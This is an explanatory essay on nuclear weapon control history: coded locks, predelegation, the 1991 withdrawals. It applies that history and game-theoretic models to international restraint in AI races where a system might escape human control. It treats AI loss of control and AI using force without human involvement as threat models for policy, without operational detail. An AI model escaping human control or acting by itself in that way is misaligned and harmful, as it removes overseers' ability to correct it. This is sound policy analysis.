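By the end of 1960 the United States had almost 3,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, many of them meant for allied forces. An allied pilot would fly the aircraft, while an American soldier held custody of the bomb, sometimes alone and armed only with a rifle. A Los Alamos employee touring the bases with members of Congress's atomic energy committee told one such soldier to shoot at the bombs if he suspected misuse. The group's report alarmed the new president, John F. Kennedy.

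The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, an index of presidential orders, includes an April 1961 order on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more of the weapons to allies until there were plans to fit them with locks. Officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon, or that a deranged individual might try to fire one.

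The computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) writes in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that distrust of allies was the original motive for the locks. Greece and Turkey, for instance, were both NATO members but bitter rivals. Bellovin mentions that in 1974 the army and air force of one of the two countries apparently had a standoff over American warheads.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

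On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered a coded lock, later called a permissive action link, for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands. Attached to the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), was a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

- to stop a single "psychotic" individual
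- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to keep American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle
- to make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it.

He thought the equipment then available would probably stop a lone individual and would deter troops from acting without orders. It could not guarantee protection against thieves, who might work round the lock if they had enough time. A guarantee would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tampered with it.

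Wiesner estimated the cost of five programmes for locking weapons. The smallest, at 2.9 million dollars, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert. Locking everything assigned to allied forces would cost 10.2 million. The largest, at 23.4 million, added the weapons of American forces committed to NATO, including those on aircraft carriers in European waters. Kennedy chose the largest, so his order treated American troops as a possible risk too. But locking only the allies' weapons would have insulted them, and Kennedy told his defence secretary to consult the State Department about the politics of the schedule.

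### How the lock works, and why commanders disliked it

The lock interrupts something the weapon needs to explode. Bellovin, who worked only from public sources, thinks the lock most likely controls switches on the circuit that carries high voltage to the detonators, and that the right code closes the circuit. Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and too many wrong attempts disable the weapon permanently. One weapons designer compared the difficulty of bypassing a modern lock to that of removing a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". Taking the device apart should not help a thief, because the secret that arms it is not stored inside.

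The locks of 1962 were much cruder. Aircraft bombs and warheads for longer-range missiles got an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs had a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, without which the bomb would not work. The plugs for those bombs, and for shorter-range missiles and artillery shells, would be kept in safes designed to destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon so small that soldiers might carry it close to the front, was among the weapons an enemy could most easily have captured, but Wiesner's programme had no hardware for it.

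American commanders opposed the locks. They resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and feared that a lock might fail or the code might not arrive when they had orders to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that one device could not make the weapons both safer and quicker to use, and they cared more about readiness. An official review under General Earle Partridge gave the commanders some support. It found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but called for more protection against the seizure of those assigned to allies, according to a National Security Archive account reprinted by OpEdNews.

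Wiesner rejected the reliability objection. He wrote that the lock was simple enough not to make a weapon less reliable, so the remaining problem was communicating the code. Headquarters at any level could hold the code. In an emergency, the president could even release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the same readiness and risk as before the lock was fitted.

Bellovin reports that the generals changed their minds because locked weapons could go closer to the front, since the Soviet army would be less able to use any it captured. Shipments to Europe resumed, and by the early 1970s the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons there, more than twice as many as before. The locks contributed to that growth by removing the fear of losing control that had made Kennedy stop the shipments, though they were not its only cause.

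Progress was still slow. The government gave the project the highest national priority in March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, but that August the Pentagon put off deciding whether to fit similar locks to its Minuteman missiles in the United States. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974. Half the locks in service in 1981 were mechanical combination locks, and the missiles on American submarines got a comparable system only by 1997. Bellovin also repeats the story that the launch code for the land-based missiles was set to eight zeros for years, which would have made it worthless. The Air Force has denied the story.

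### Authority given out in advance

While engineers worked on taking control of nuclear weapons away from junior officers, a few senior officers had the authority to use them without asking the president. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a draft "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" from February 1957. President Eisenhower approved the policy that May to ensure retaliation if he could not give the order himself.

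In Kennedy's first days in office, Bundy wrote to warn him that a commander who faced a large Soviet attack and could not reach the president could start a nuclear holocaust on his own initiative. Kennedy let the arrangement stand. The rules on allied weapons were unclear even to his own staff. In July 1962, six weeks after the order on locks, his military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, had to ask a major to find out what authority the president and NATO's commander held over the transfer, release and use of nuclear weapons. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* reports the major's conclusion that in a war the president could hand American weapons to allies under whatever procedures he thought necessary.

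The two policies conflict less than they seem to. A lock makes everyone below a certain level ask for the code, and predelegation sets that level. The Kennedy administration trusted a handful of generals and admirals with more authority than it would give a pilot or a sergeant. It still accepted less control than it could have had, because it feared a failure to retaliate more than it feared a disloyal or mistaken commander. The details of predelegation stayed secret for decades, and it could not deter enemies who knew nothing about it, so its main benefit was the ability to retaliate if deterrence failed.

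### A coup in Moscow

The largest nuclear withdrawals in history began with US fears about who controlled Soviet weapons. On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday home in Crimea and cut his communications, including the link to his nuclear briefcase. They announced their takeover the next day. The coup collapsed within three days, but during it US intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. Washington was unsure who had controlled the arsenal during the coup, and less sure who would control it if the Soviet Union broke up.

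Tactical weapons, meaning short-range ones for use on or near a battlefield, caused the most concern. The Soviet Union had between 15,000 and 21,700 of them. They were small and scattered, and nationalist movements were growing in the republics where some of them had been kept. In early September President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for new disarmament proposals, and three weeks later he announced them on television.

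Under the first of these Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical warheads and remove tactical weapons from its ships and attack submarines. Bush also took bombers off alert and cancelled several missile projects. Gorbachev replied with matching steps on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, extended them on 29 January 1992.

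| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads on land | Destroy all | Destroy all, and nuclear mines too |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Bring ashore; destroy some, store the rest | Bring ashore; Yeltsin promised to destroy a third |
| Anti-aircraft warheads | None left in service | Move to central storage; Yeltsin promised to destroy half |
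| Tactical bombs for air forces | Keep | Keep; Yeltsin promised to destroy half |
| Estimated tactical stockpile in 1991 | 7,165 | 15,000–21,700 |
| Estimated tactical stockpile in 2001 | 1,670 | 3,590 |

Corin puts the total withdrawn from service at perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals up to the time he was writing, around 2003. Both countries removed nuclear weapons from their ground forces. By July 1992 the United States had withdrawn all its nuclear weapons from South Korea and most of those in Europe, leaving at most a few hundred aircraft bombs there. The number of sites where it stored nuclear weapons of any kind fell from 164 in 1985 to 22 in 2001. Russia brought the last tactical warheads home from the other former Soviet republics by the spring of 1992.

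### Why Bush did not want a treaty

START, the treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate. Bush said this moment called for "swifter, bolder action". The Soviet Union ceased to exist that December, probably before negotiators could have drafted a new treaty if they had started in September.

Acting alone also let a few people in the White House move before anyone could object. Koch, a former American arms control official, recounts in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that allies and the Soviet leadership learned of the plan only hours before the speech. Bush telephoned Yeltsin as well as Gorbachev, which shows how unclear it had become who was in charge in Moscow. The American steps did not depend on Soviet reciprocity, except for the proposals for talks and for a new treaty on long-range missiles, which became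 START II.

None of the pledges on tactical weapons came with inspections or even an exchange of figures. Warheads are much harder to count than the missiles and silos that earlier treaties had covered, since a nuclear artillery shell fits in a small truck and the gun that fires it looks the same as any other. But Washington also had less need to check than usual. It believed it would be safer without its own short-range weapons whatever Moscow did, and safer still if the Soviet army also gathered up its warheads, so even partial Soviet compliance was worth having.

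### Weapons that nobody much wanted

The Americans were giving up weapons that had lost most of their purpose. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already asked his staff to study tactical weapons, and they recommended scrapping the nuclear artillery shells, which were troublesome, expensive and largely obsolete because of accurate conventional weapons. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff strongly opposed this, especially its head, Paul Wolfowitz. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s. After German reunification in 1990, short-range missiles in West Germany could hit little except Germany itself and its newly democratic neighbors.

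Sceptics therefore argue that the initiatives only publicised cuts that would have happened anyway. The Russian parliamentarian Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons in question were heading for retirement too. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush also took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, before anyone feared a coup.

Fear is still the best explanation of the timing. Washington had debated for years whether the weapons were obsolete without settling the matter. Bush announced his package five weeks after the coup failed, and it went further than either Powell's staff or Scowcroft had proposed. The private reasoning of Bush's advisers, as Powell describes it in his memoirs, fits this sequence. Fear seems to have been strong enough to overcome Wolfowitz's objections to giving up weapons of little use. But the United States kept its tactical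 bombs for aircraft, which it still valued, so there is no sign that fear could have made it give up more useful weapons.

Bush's fear was also partly mistaken. Corin notes that the Soviet military had the same worry. In 1990 and early 1991, before the coup, it had already pulled tactical weapons back to Russia from every republic except Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, where it also kept long-range missiles or bombers. The Soviet military moved its own weapons because it feared losing them, which fits the definition of fear of losing control better than anything Bush did, although it kept the warheads it moved.

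### What Russia did with the rest

The evidence about compliance is poor for both sides. Bush's pledge covered 850 warheads for the Lance missile, yet by 1997 the United States had dismantled 1,170. Outsiders don't know how many warheads the Soviet Union started with, and their estimates vary by more than the entire American reduction.

In 2000 Russia told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its pledges. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said there was considerable concern that it had not, particularly about warheads for the ground forces. Moscow answered, correctly, that the pledges were gestures of goodwill and not obligations. American estimates still give Russia between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, and some of its newer ground-launched missiles can carry them. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced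 that he was stationing tactical weapons in Belarus, a kind of deployment Moscow had ended in 1992. The US Congress has also ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines.

If a state restrains a weapon because it fears losing control of it, that restraint should weaken once control improves. Russia's behaviour is consistent with this. By the 2000s its army was no longer falling apart and its storage sites were far better guarded. But its conventional forces were also now weaker than NATO's, which gave Moscow the same reason to want tactical weapons that Washington had in the 1950s. The record isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the pledges had no inspectors or legal force to slow Russia's shift.

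### Helping a rival keep control

Although a government is usually glad when its rival's weapons fail, the United States had reason to want the Soviet Union to keep control of its nuclear weapons. A warhead that a Soviet officer fired without orders would still have killed Americans, and Washington might have responded with a war that neither government wanted. Stolen warheads could have ended up anywhere. In late 1991 Congress set aside up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, only months after the United States had been aiming missiles at the sites where they were stored.

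The American and Soviet governments had accepted this reasoning long before. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct hotline. It used a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than a telephone, partly because written messages leave less room for misunderstanding and give the reader time to think. A leader who had lost control of a weapon could use the hotline to tell the other side quickly, though it could not stop anyone from firing one.

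An agreement of 30 September 1971 made that possibility a duty. Each side promised to warn the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and risk war, and to try to make the weapon harmless. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk, and to announce test launches that would fly beyond its borders towards the other. Such warnings are the nearest nuclear precedent for a channel on AI incidents. The two countries also undertook to maintain and improve their safeguards against unauthorised use, but only as each "deems necessary". The agreement did not allow either to inspect the other's safeguards or require either to give up weapons.

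American officials began describing their locks in public in 1962, partly hoping that Moscow would copy the idea. Bellovin reports that in 1971 the United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union, which declined because it preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". The Soviet system required the military, the KGB and a political officer to act together. That protects well against one rogue officer, but much less well against a coup whose leaders include the defence minister and the head of the KGB.

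In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan to explain why Washington shared such technology on some occasions and withheld it on others. Washington wanted to prevent accidents in every case, so that motive cannot explain the differences. Ding attributes much of the variation to the technology itself. A government can share a simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a bomb, in a speech. But a sophisticated lock is built into the weapon, and helping another country make one requires long conversations between weapons scientists, in which either side may reveal how its bombs work. Such help depends on experts who already know and trust one another.

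Russia and China in the 1990s illustrate the difference. American and Russian laboratory scientists built close working relations, then improved the security of Russian warheads and nuclear materials together. China asked for lock technology in the same decade but did not get it, according to Bellovin. The former Los Alamos director Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China had been eager to learn from the Americans in most areas of nuclear science. But contacts between the weapons laboratories were only a few years old when accusations of Chinese espionage ended them in 1999. Ding's explanation is hard to separate from a more ordinary one, since the United States had more reason to worry about a collapsing Russia than about a stable China, and a scandal would have damaged most programmes.

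Cooperation with China later recovered, and the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. By July 2026, when experts met there, rivalry had derailed the official programme, and NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, was helping to keep an unofficial dialogue going.

Help of this kind has a drawback even when it succeeds. A government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons more widely and keep them readier to fire, as the American generals realised in the 1960s, and it loses one reason to have fewer of them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns similarly that advice on making an AI system safer may also make it more capable. It suggests that Washington might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting with Beijing than to cooperate on technical matters.

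## When is it rational to hold back from a technology that might escape control?

In most of the cases so far, governments gave up a feared weapon only when they lost little by doing so. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain this pattern and what would have to change for governments to hold back from a more valuable technology.

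This model is only illustrative, and its numbers are arbitrary. Two equally capable states each decide once whether to race for a technology or hold back. A state that races alone wins a prize worth 100, and the other state loses 100. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win or lose, so the contest is worth 0 to each on average. But any race may end in disaster because the technology escapes control. In a disaster, neither state gets the prize and each loses 1,000, whoever caused it. The probability of disaster is p1 if one state races and p2 if both do.

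Suppose p1 is 5 per cent. A state that races alone then has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000, which averages 95 − 50 = 45. Its rival averages −95 − 50 = −145. The table gives one state's average results for three levels of danger. The other state's results are the same with the roles reversed.

| Danger if one races / if both race | Rival holds: I hold | Rival holds: I race | Rival races: I hold | Rival races: I race | Best choice |
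|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 0 | 45 | −145 | −100 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 15% / 20% | 0 | −65 | −235 | −200 | Do what the rival does |
| 15% / 30% | 0 | −65 | −235 | −300 | Hold, whatever the rival does |

With dangers of 5 and 10 per cent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, but if both race they average −100, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. A promise to hold back gives little assurance on its own, since either state gains 45 by breaking it.

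With 15 and 20 per cent, a state no longer wants to race against a rival that holds back, but it still doesn't want to be left behind. The outcome of this assurance game depends on trust, though perhaps less trust than one would expect. A state is 65 worse off racing than holding back if its rival holds back, and 35 worse off holding back than racing if its rival races. So it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 35 per cent chance that its rival will too.

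If one racer creates a 15 per cent danger and two create 30 per cent, a second racer adds so much danger that a state would rather lose the race than join it. If one racer creates a 5 per cent danger but two create 20 per cent, the states are in what game theorists call a game of chicken. Each wants to be the only racer, so each has a reason to start early and make the other give way.

### How much danger is enough?

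Let V be the prize and C the cost of disaster. Against a rival that holds back, a racing state gets V with probability 1 − p1 and loses C with probability p1. Holding back gives it 0, so racing pays only if

(1 − p1)V > p1C, or p1 < V/(V + C).

For a prize of 100 and a disaster of 1,000, this threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9.1 per cent. If the prize is worth 5, it falls to about 0.5 per cent. A government can therefore give up a weapon of little value because of a danger it would accept for a more valuable one. This fits the American renunciation of germ weapons.

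The condition changes once the rival is racing, because the state then faces some danger whatever it does and only the extra danger from joining matters. Joining is rational if p2 − p1 is less than (1 − p1)V/C, where V now stands for the loss from defeat. When p1 is 15 per cent, the threshold is 8.5 percentage points, which is why distrustful states race when the joint danger, p2, is 20 per cent but not when it is 30 per cent.

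The result depends heavily on how bad defeat would be. If a government thinks defeat would be as bad as the disaster itself, holding back against a racing rival is worth −1,000 for certain, and joining the race is better unless disaster is certain. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of this reasoning. An American government thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop it if America does not, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it goes ahead. The paper argues that such a race defeats itself and that the way out is to convince each state that the other will hold back. In the illustrative model, too, even a state that fears defeat this much would hold back if it trusted its rival to do so and put the danger of racing alone above 9.1 per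 cent.

The physicist Arthur Compton helped lead the American atomic bomb project. When colleagues discussed whether the first test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

### When states disagree about the danger

So far both states have shared one estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that one government puts the dangers at 5 and 10 per cent, while the other puts them at 15 and 20. The optimistic government races whatever its rival does. The worried government would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, but it expects the rival to race, so it races too. By its own estimate, its expected payoff is then −200.

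If the worried government put the danger at 15 per cent when one state races and 30 per cent when both do, it would hold back even though the optimistic government would go on racing. The danger would be lower than in a two-sided race, but the more careful state would lose the contest and still face the risk of disaster.

Restraint can also fail when both governments are worried. Suppose each puts the dangers at 15 and 20 per cent but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is an optimist. Each would hold back if it saw at least a 35 per cent chance that the other would too, and it sees a 60 per cent chance that the other is worried. But if each also thinks that half of all worried rivals would race out of suspicion, it puts the chance that the other holds back at only 30 per cent. Both then race, although neither wanted to and neither was wrong about the technology.

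Warning a rival about the danger may not help. A government that wants to race gains if its rival becomes frightened and stops, so it has a motive to exaggerate, and the rival has a reason to discount the warning. Evidence that both sides can test for themselves should be more persuasive. A government that doubts the danger can learn from inspections that its rival has stopped, but not that it should stop too, so inspections alone do not solve this problem.

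### What published models add

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers it by less than 1, depending on how hostile the two states are. In this model, greater hostility never makes the race safer.

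Safety improvements can make a race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low hostility, a leading state and a trailing state both deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the trailing state can hold back, and above 20 per cent the leader can too. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent may therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Similarly, in the illustrative model, two trusting states that face dangers of 15 and 20 per cent hold back and run no risk, but if better engineering reduces the dangers to 5 and 10 per cent, both race and run a risk of 10 per cent. Past a certain point, further improvements do reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues also find that a state slightly behind a hostile rival is especially tempted to cut corners on safety, because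 it can win only by doing so.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches results close to those in the table with a very different model. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop the technology, while safety research advances at a steady speed. A disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, keeping pace with safety research is stable and an all-out race is not. In between, either can happen. In one example, racing stops being stable only at twice the level of danger at which restraint becomes possible.

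In this model too, greater danger favours restraint. Faster safety research also favours it, because companies that wait for the research give up less growth. This is consistent with the finding of Stafford and colleagues, which concerns work that makes today's most powerful system safer and so less risky to deploy. A government that wants restraint to last may get more from spending on the research that companies are waiting for than from spending on the safety of the current system.

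*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that a state which wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If two states are equally capable, the prize is winner-takes-all and there is little uncertainty about who would win, the paper's formulas imply that a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if it thinks catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. To pause while the rival races, it must think catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. Both thresholds fall when there is more uncertainty about the technology, because racing is then less likely to bring victory.

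However, the "pause" in this model is milder than a ban, because even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins, safely. The result supports slow, careful development more than it supports giving up the technology, which would deny both states the prize.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, the second player to move faces the same chance of total loss whatever it does, so waiting protects nobody. The size of the risk then has no effect on the decision to race, and there is a "suicide region" in which players race although they expect to lose by it. The illustrative model gives the same answer against a racing rival if a second racer adds no danger. With a 15 per cent risk either way, joining is worth −150 and holding back −235. The models differ mainly in whether one state's restraint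 makes the world safer. If either state alone could build a system that escapes, and one of them is certain to try, the other gains little safety by stopping.

What a state knows about its rival also matters. *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that when states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is wide but cut safety sharply to win if it is narrow. Overall, openness reduces the risk, except when a small lead is nearly enough to decide the race. States can also take needless risks because they overestimate a rival. American physicists worked on the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one, but Germany had surrendered by the time they tested it in July 1945.

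### A cliff edge that nobody can locate

These models mostly assume that the players know how likely the danger is. With AI, governments may be more uncertain about how capable a system must be before people can no longer control it. The best experiments on uncertainty about such thresholds come from climate change research.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about climate. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at one euro. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, so the buyer got back less than the chip's price, but the group as a whole gained from the 10-cent chips. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost 15 euros. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and made pledges, neither of which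 was binding.

Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss avoided the loss. All ten groups avoided it when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros. Twenty groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and for half of them the loss was uncertain too. All 20 failed to avoid the loss. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of success, and the other four had at most a 20 per cent chance.

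When the threshold was uncertain, the players proposed higher targets but bought fewer chips than when they knew it. Their proposals averaged about 166 chips, but they bought fewer than 80. About four in five players bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent bought at least as many as they had pledged when they knew the threshold.

When players know the threshold, each contribution is decisive, because one missing share can make the whole group lose. When the threshold is very uncertain, one more chip reduces the danger only slightly, so each player is tempted to leave it to others. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation should break down. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the threshold lies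 within a range of w chips, buying one reduces the chance of losing 15 euros by 1/w. The purchase pays only if 15/w is more than 0.95, so the range must be narrower than about 15.8 chips.

The students behaved much as predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups in ten made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of being safe. A fairly small increase in uncertainty, to a range of 140 to 160, ended cooperation, and every group failed.

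Better forecasts may help, even if they arrive late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. When groups knew the threshold, nine in ten contributed the 120 dollars needed. Only three in ten reached that sum when the threshold could lie between 0 and 240 dollars. Seven in ten did when a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between 108 and 132 dollars, but a vaguer warning barely helped. With so few groups, the improvement after the precise warning could be due to chance, and only two of the ten groups given that warning contributed the 132 dollars that would have made them safe.

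This is discouraging for restraint on AI, because experts disagree about whether a point of no return exists at all, let alone where it lies. A slightly larger training run may look too small to matter by itself. But the experiments are an imperfect guide to how great powers would behave. No player could win by letting the others fail, so restraint should be harder between real rivals than in the game. On the other hand, two governments may find it easier to watch and respond to each other than ten students who choose only once. Uncertainty about the threshold also has a different effect from uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which makes pausing easier in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

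### Why checking can reveal too much

The verification two states need depends on which game they are in. If each is better off holding back whatever the other does, they need none. In an assurance game, they need enough to keep suspicion low. In a prisoner's dilemma, they must detect cheating quickly enough to make it unprofitable.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of building such checks into AI chips, offers a simple way to see why cheating must be detected quickly. It gives continued cooperation a value of 1 and disaster a value of 0. If winning is worth 2 and defeat 0, a cheater caught at once, with about an even chance of winning the race that follows, cannot gain on average if there is any risk of disaster. A cheater who stays hidden long enough to have a 90 per cent chance of winning gains on average if the risk of disaster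 is below about 44 per cent.

Letting inspectors in is the obvious remedy, but states seldom do it, even though arms races are expensive and inspections cost little. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can always prove its honesty by opening up far enough. However, inspectors who can see whether a base holds forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it.

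For an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible. If the two sides can learn enough from spies and satellites, they can do without inspections.

A state that has stopped its weapons programmes can still appear to be hiding them, as Iraq did. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries were therefore never sure that Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain likewise resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement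 of that period covered only large warships, which rivals could count without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections gave away no military secrets, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. That seems too optimistic for a technology that advances quickly. They assume that a state that catches a cheater is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement, but if it has let its own programme lapse under the agreement, it may be much worse off.

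*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large AI training runs. Data centres are big and use a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to find than a germ laboratory. But one data centre may serve commercial products, intelligence work and military programmes, and someone checking its records could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better analysis, possibly by AI, would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same records, so a government might respond by sharing less. Daley adds that a state which expects to win and stay ahead for good has little reason to give its rival any warning.

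### What the model leaves out

A state is made up of people with different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, so a short-term gain may count for more than a long-term danger. Domestic politics also affects how much checking is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, and Daley notes that neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

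Private firms complicate the model further. A firm that loses control of its technology can lose no more than everything it owns, which is far less than the damage to everyone else. Suppose it competes for the same prize of 100 but stands to lose only 200 in a disaster. Its threshold for racing alone is then 100/300, or 33 per cent, against 9.1 per cent for a state that counts the full 1,000. At a danger of 15 per cent, the state would hold back and the firm would go ahead. Two governments that both want restraint could therefore still get a race, unless they can control their own companies.

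Firms may also know things that governments and rivals do not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger when companies can hide new systems for a time before releasing them, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. If the delay is too long, the threat of a future race no longer deters companies from abandoning restraint.

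Instead of simply racing or stopping, real governments can add safeguards, go more slowly or give up only the most dangerous uses, as they often did with nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, neither side gains by breaking the bargain.

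A state may also choose partial restraint over full restraint. Suppose it could build a safer version of the technology, worth 50 instead of 100, with only a 2 per cent chance of disaster. Building it alone would bring an expected gain of 49 and an expected loss of 20, for a net value of 29. A state that would refuse to race when the chance of disaster is 15 per cent would still build this version, because holding back is worth 0. Its rival would then have a reason to build one too.

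## What have the great powers agreed about losing control of AI?

Since 2022 the United States, China and several other powers have made promises about keeping people in control of AI. None of these promises is a treaty, and none gives anyone a right of inspection. A government could drop any of them without breaking international law, though doing so might harm its relations with other countries.

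| Date | Who | What they promised | Main danger in view | Can the others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control of actions critical to nuclear use | A launch without proper human judgement | No |
| November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Joint study of the risks of the most advanced AI | Misuse and loss of control | There is little to check |
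| May 2024 | United States and China | Nothing | Each complained about the other's conduct | – |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear escalation | No |
| May 2026 | United States and China | A planned protocol on best practices | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | No method announced |
| September 2026 | United States and China | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Incidents and misunderstandings | They can see whether alerts arrive, but not whether the other side has hidden an incident |
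| November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Human involvement in major military actions | AI using force by itself | No method announced |

### Nuclear decisions and Bletchley

Britain, France and the United States made the first promise in *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for a 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy, so the promise didn't require any of them to change what they were doing.

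The word "informing" makes this promise broader than the later ones. An officer who judges whether a signal on a screen is a real missile informs the president's decision, so the three governments seem to have promised to keep people in that job too, where they caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But the promise still allows AI in the warning system. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI would improve decision-making in the nuclear forces but must never make the decisions. An officer who has only a computer's summary may be formally in control but unable to judge much for himself.

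The United States then tried to get other states to adopt the rule. In February 2023 it put nearly the same sentence into a political declaration on military AI, but it removed the sentence from the final version that November. More than 50 states endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia did not.

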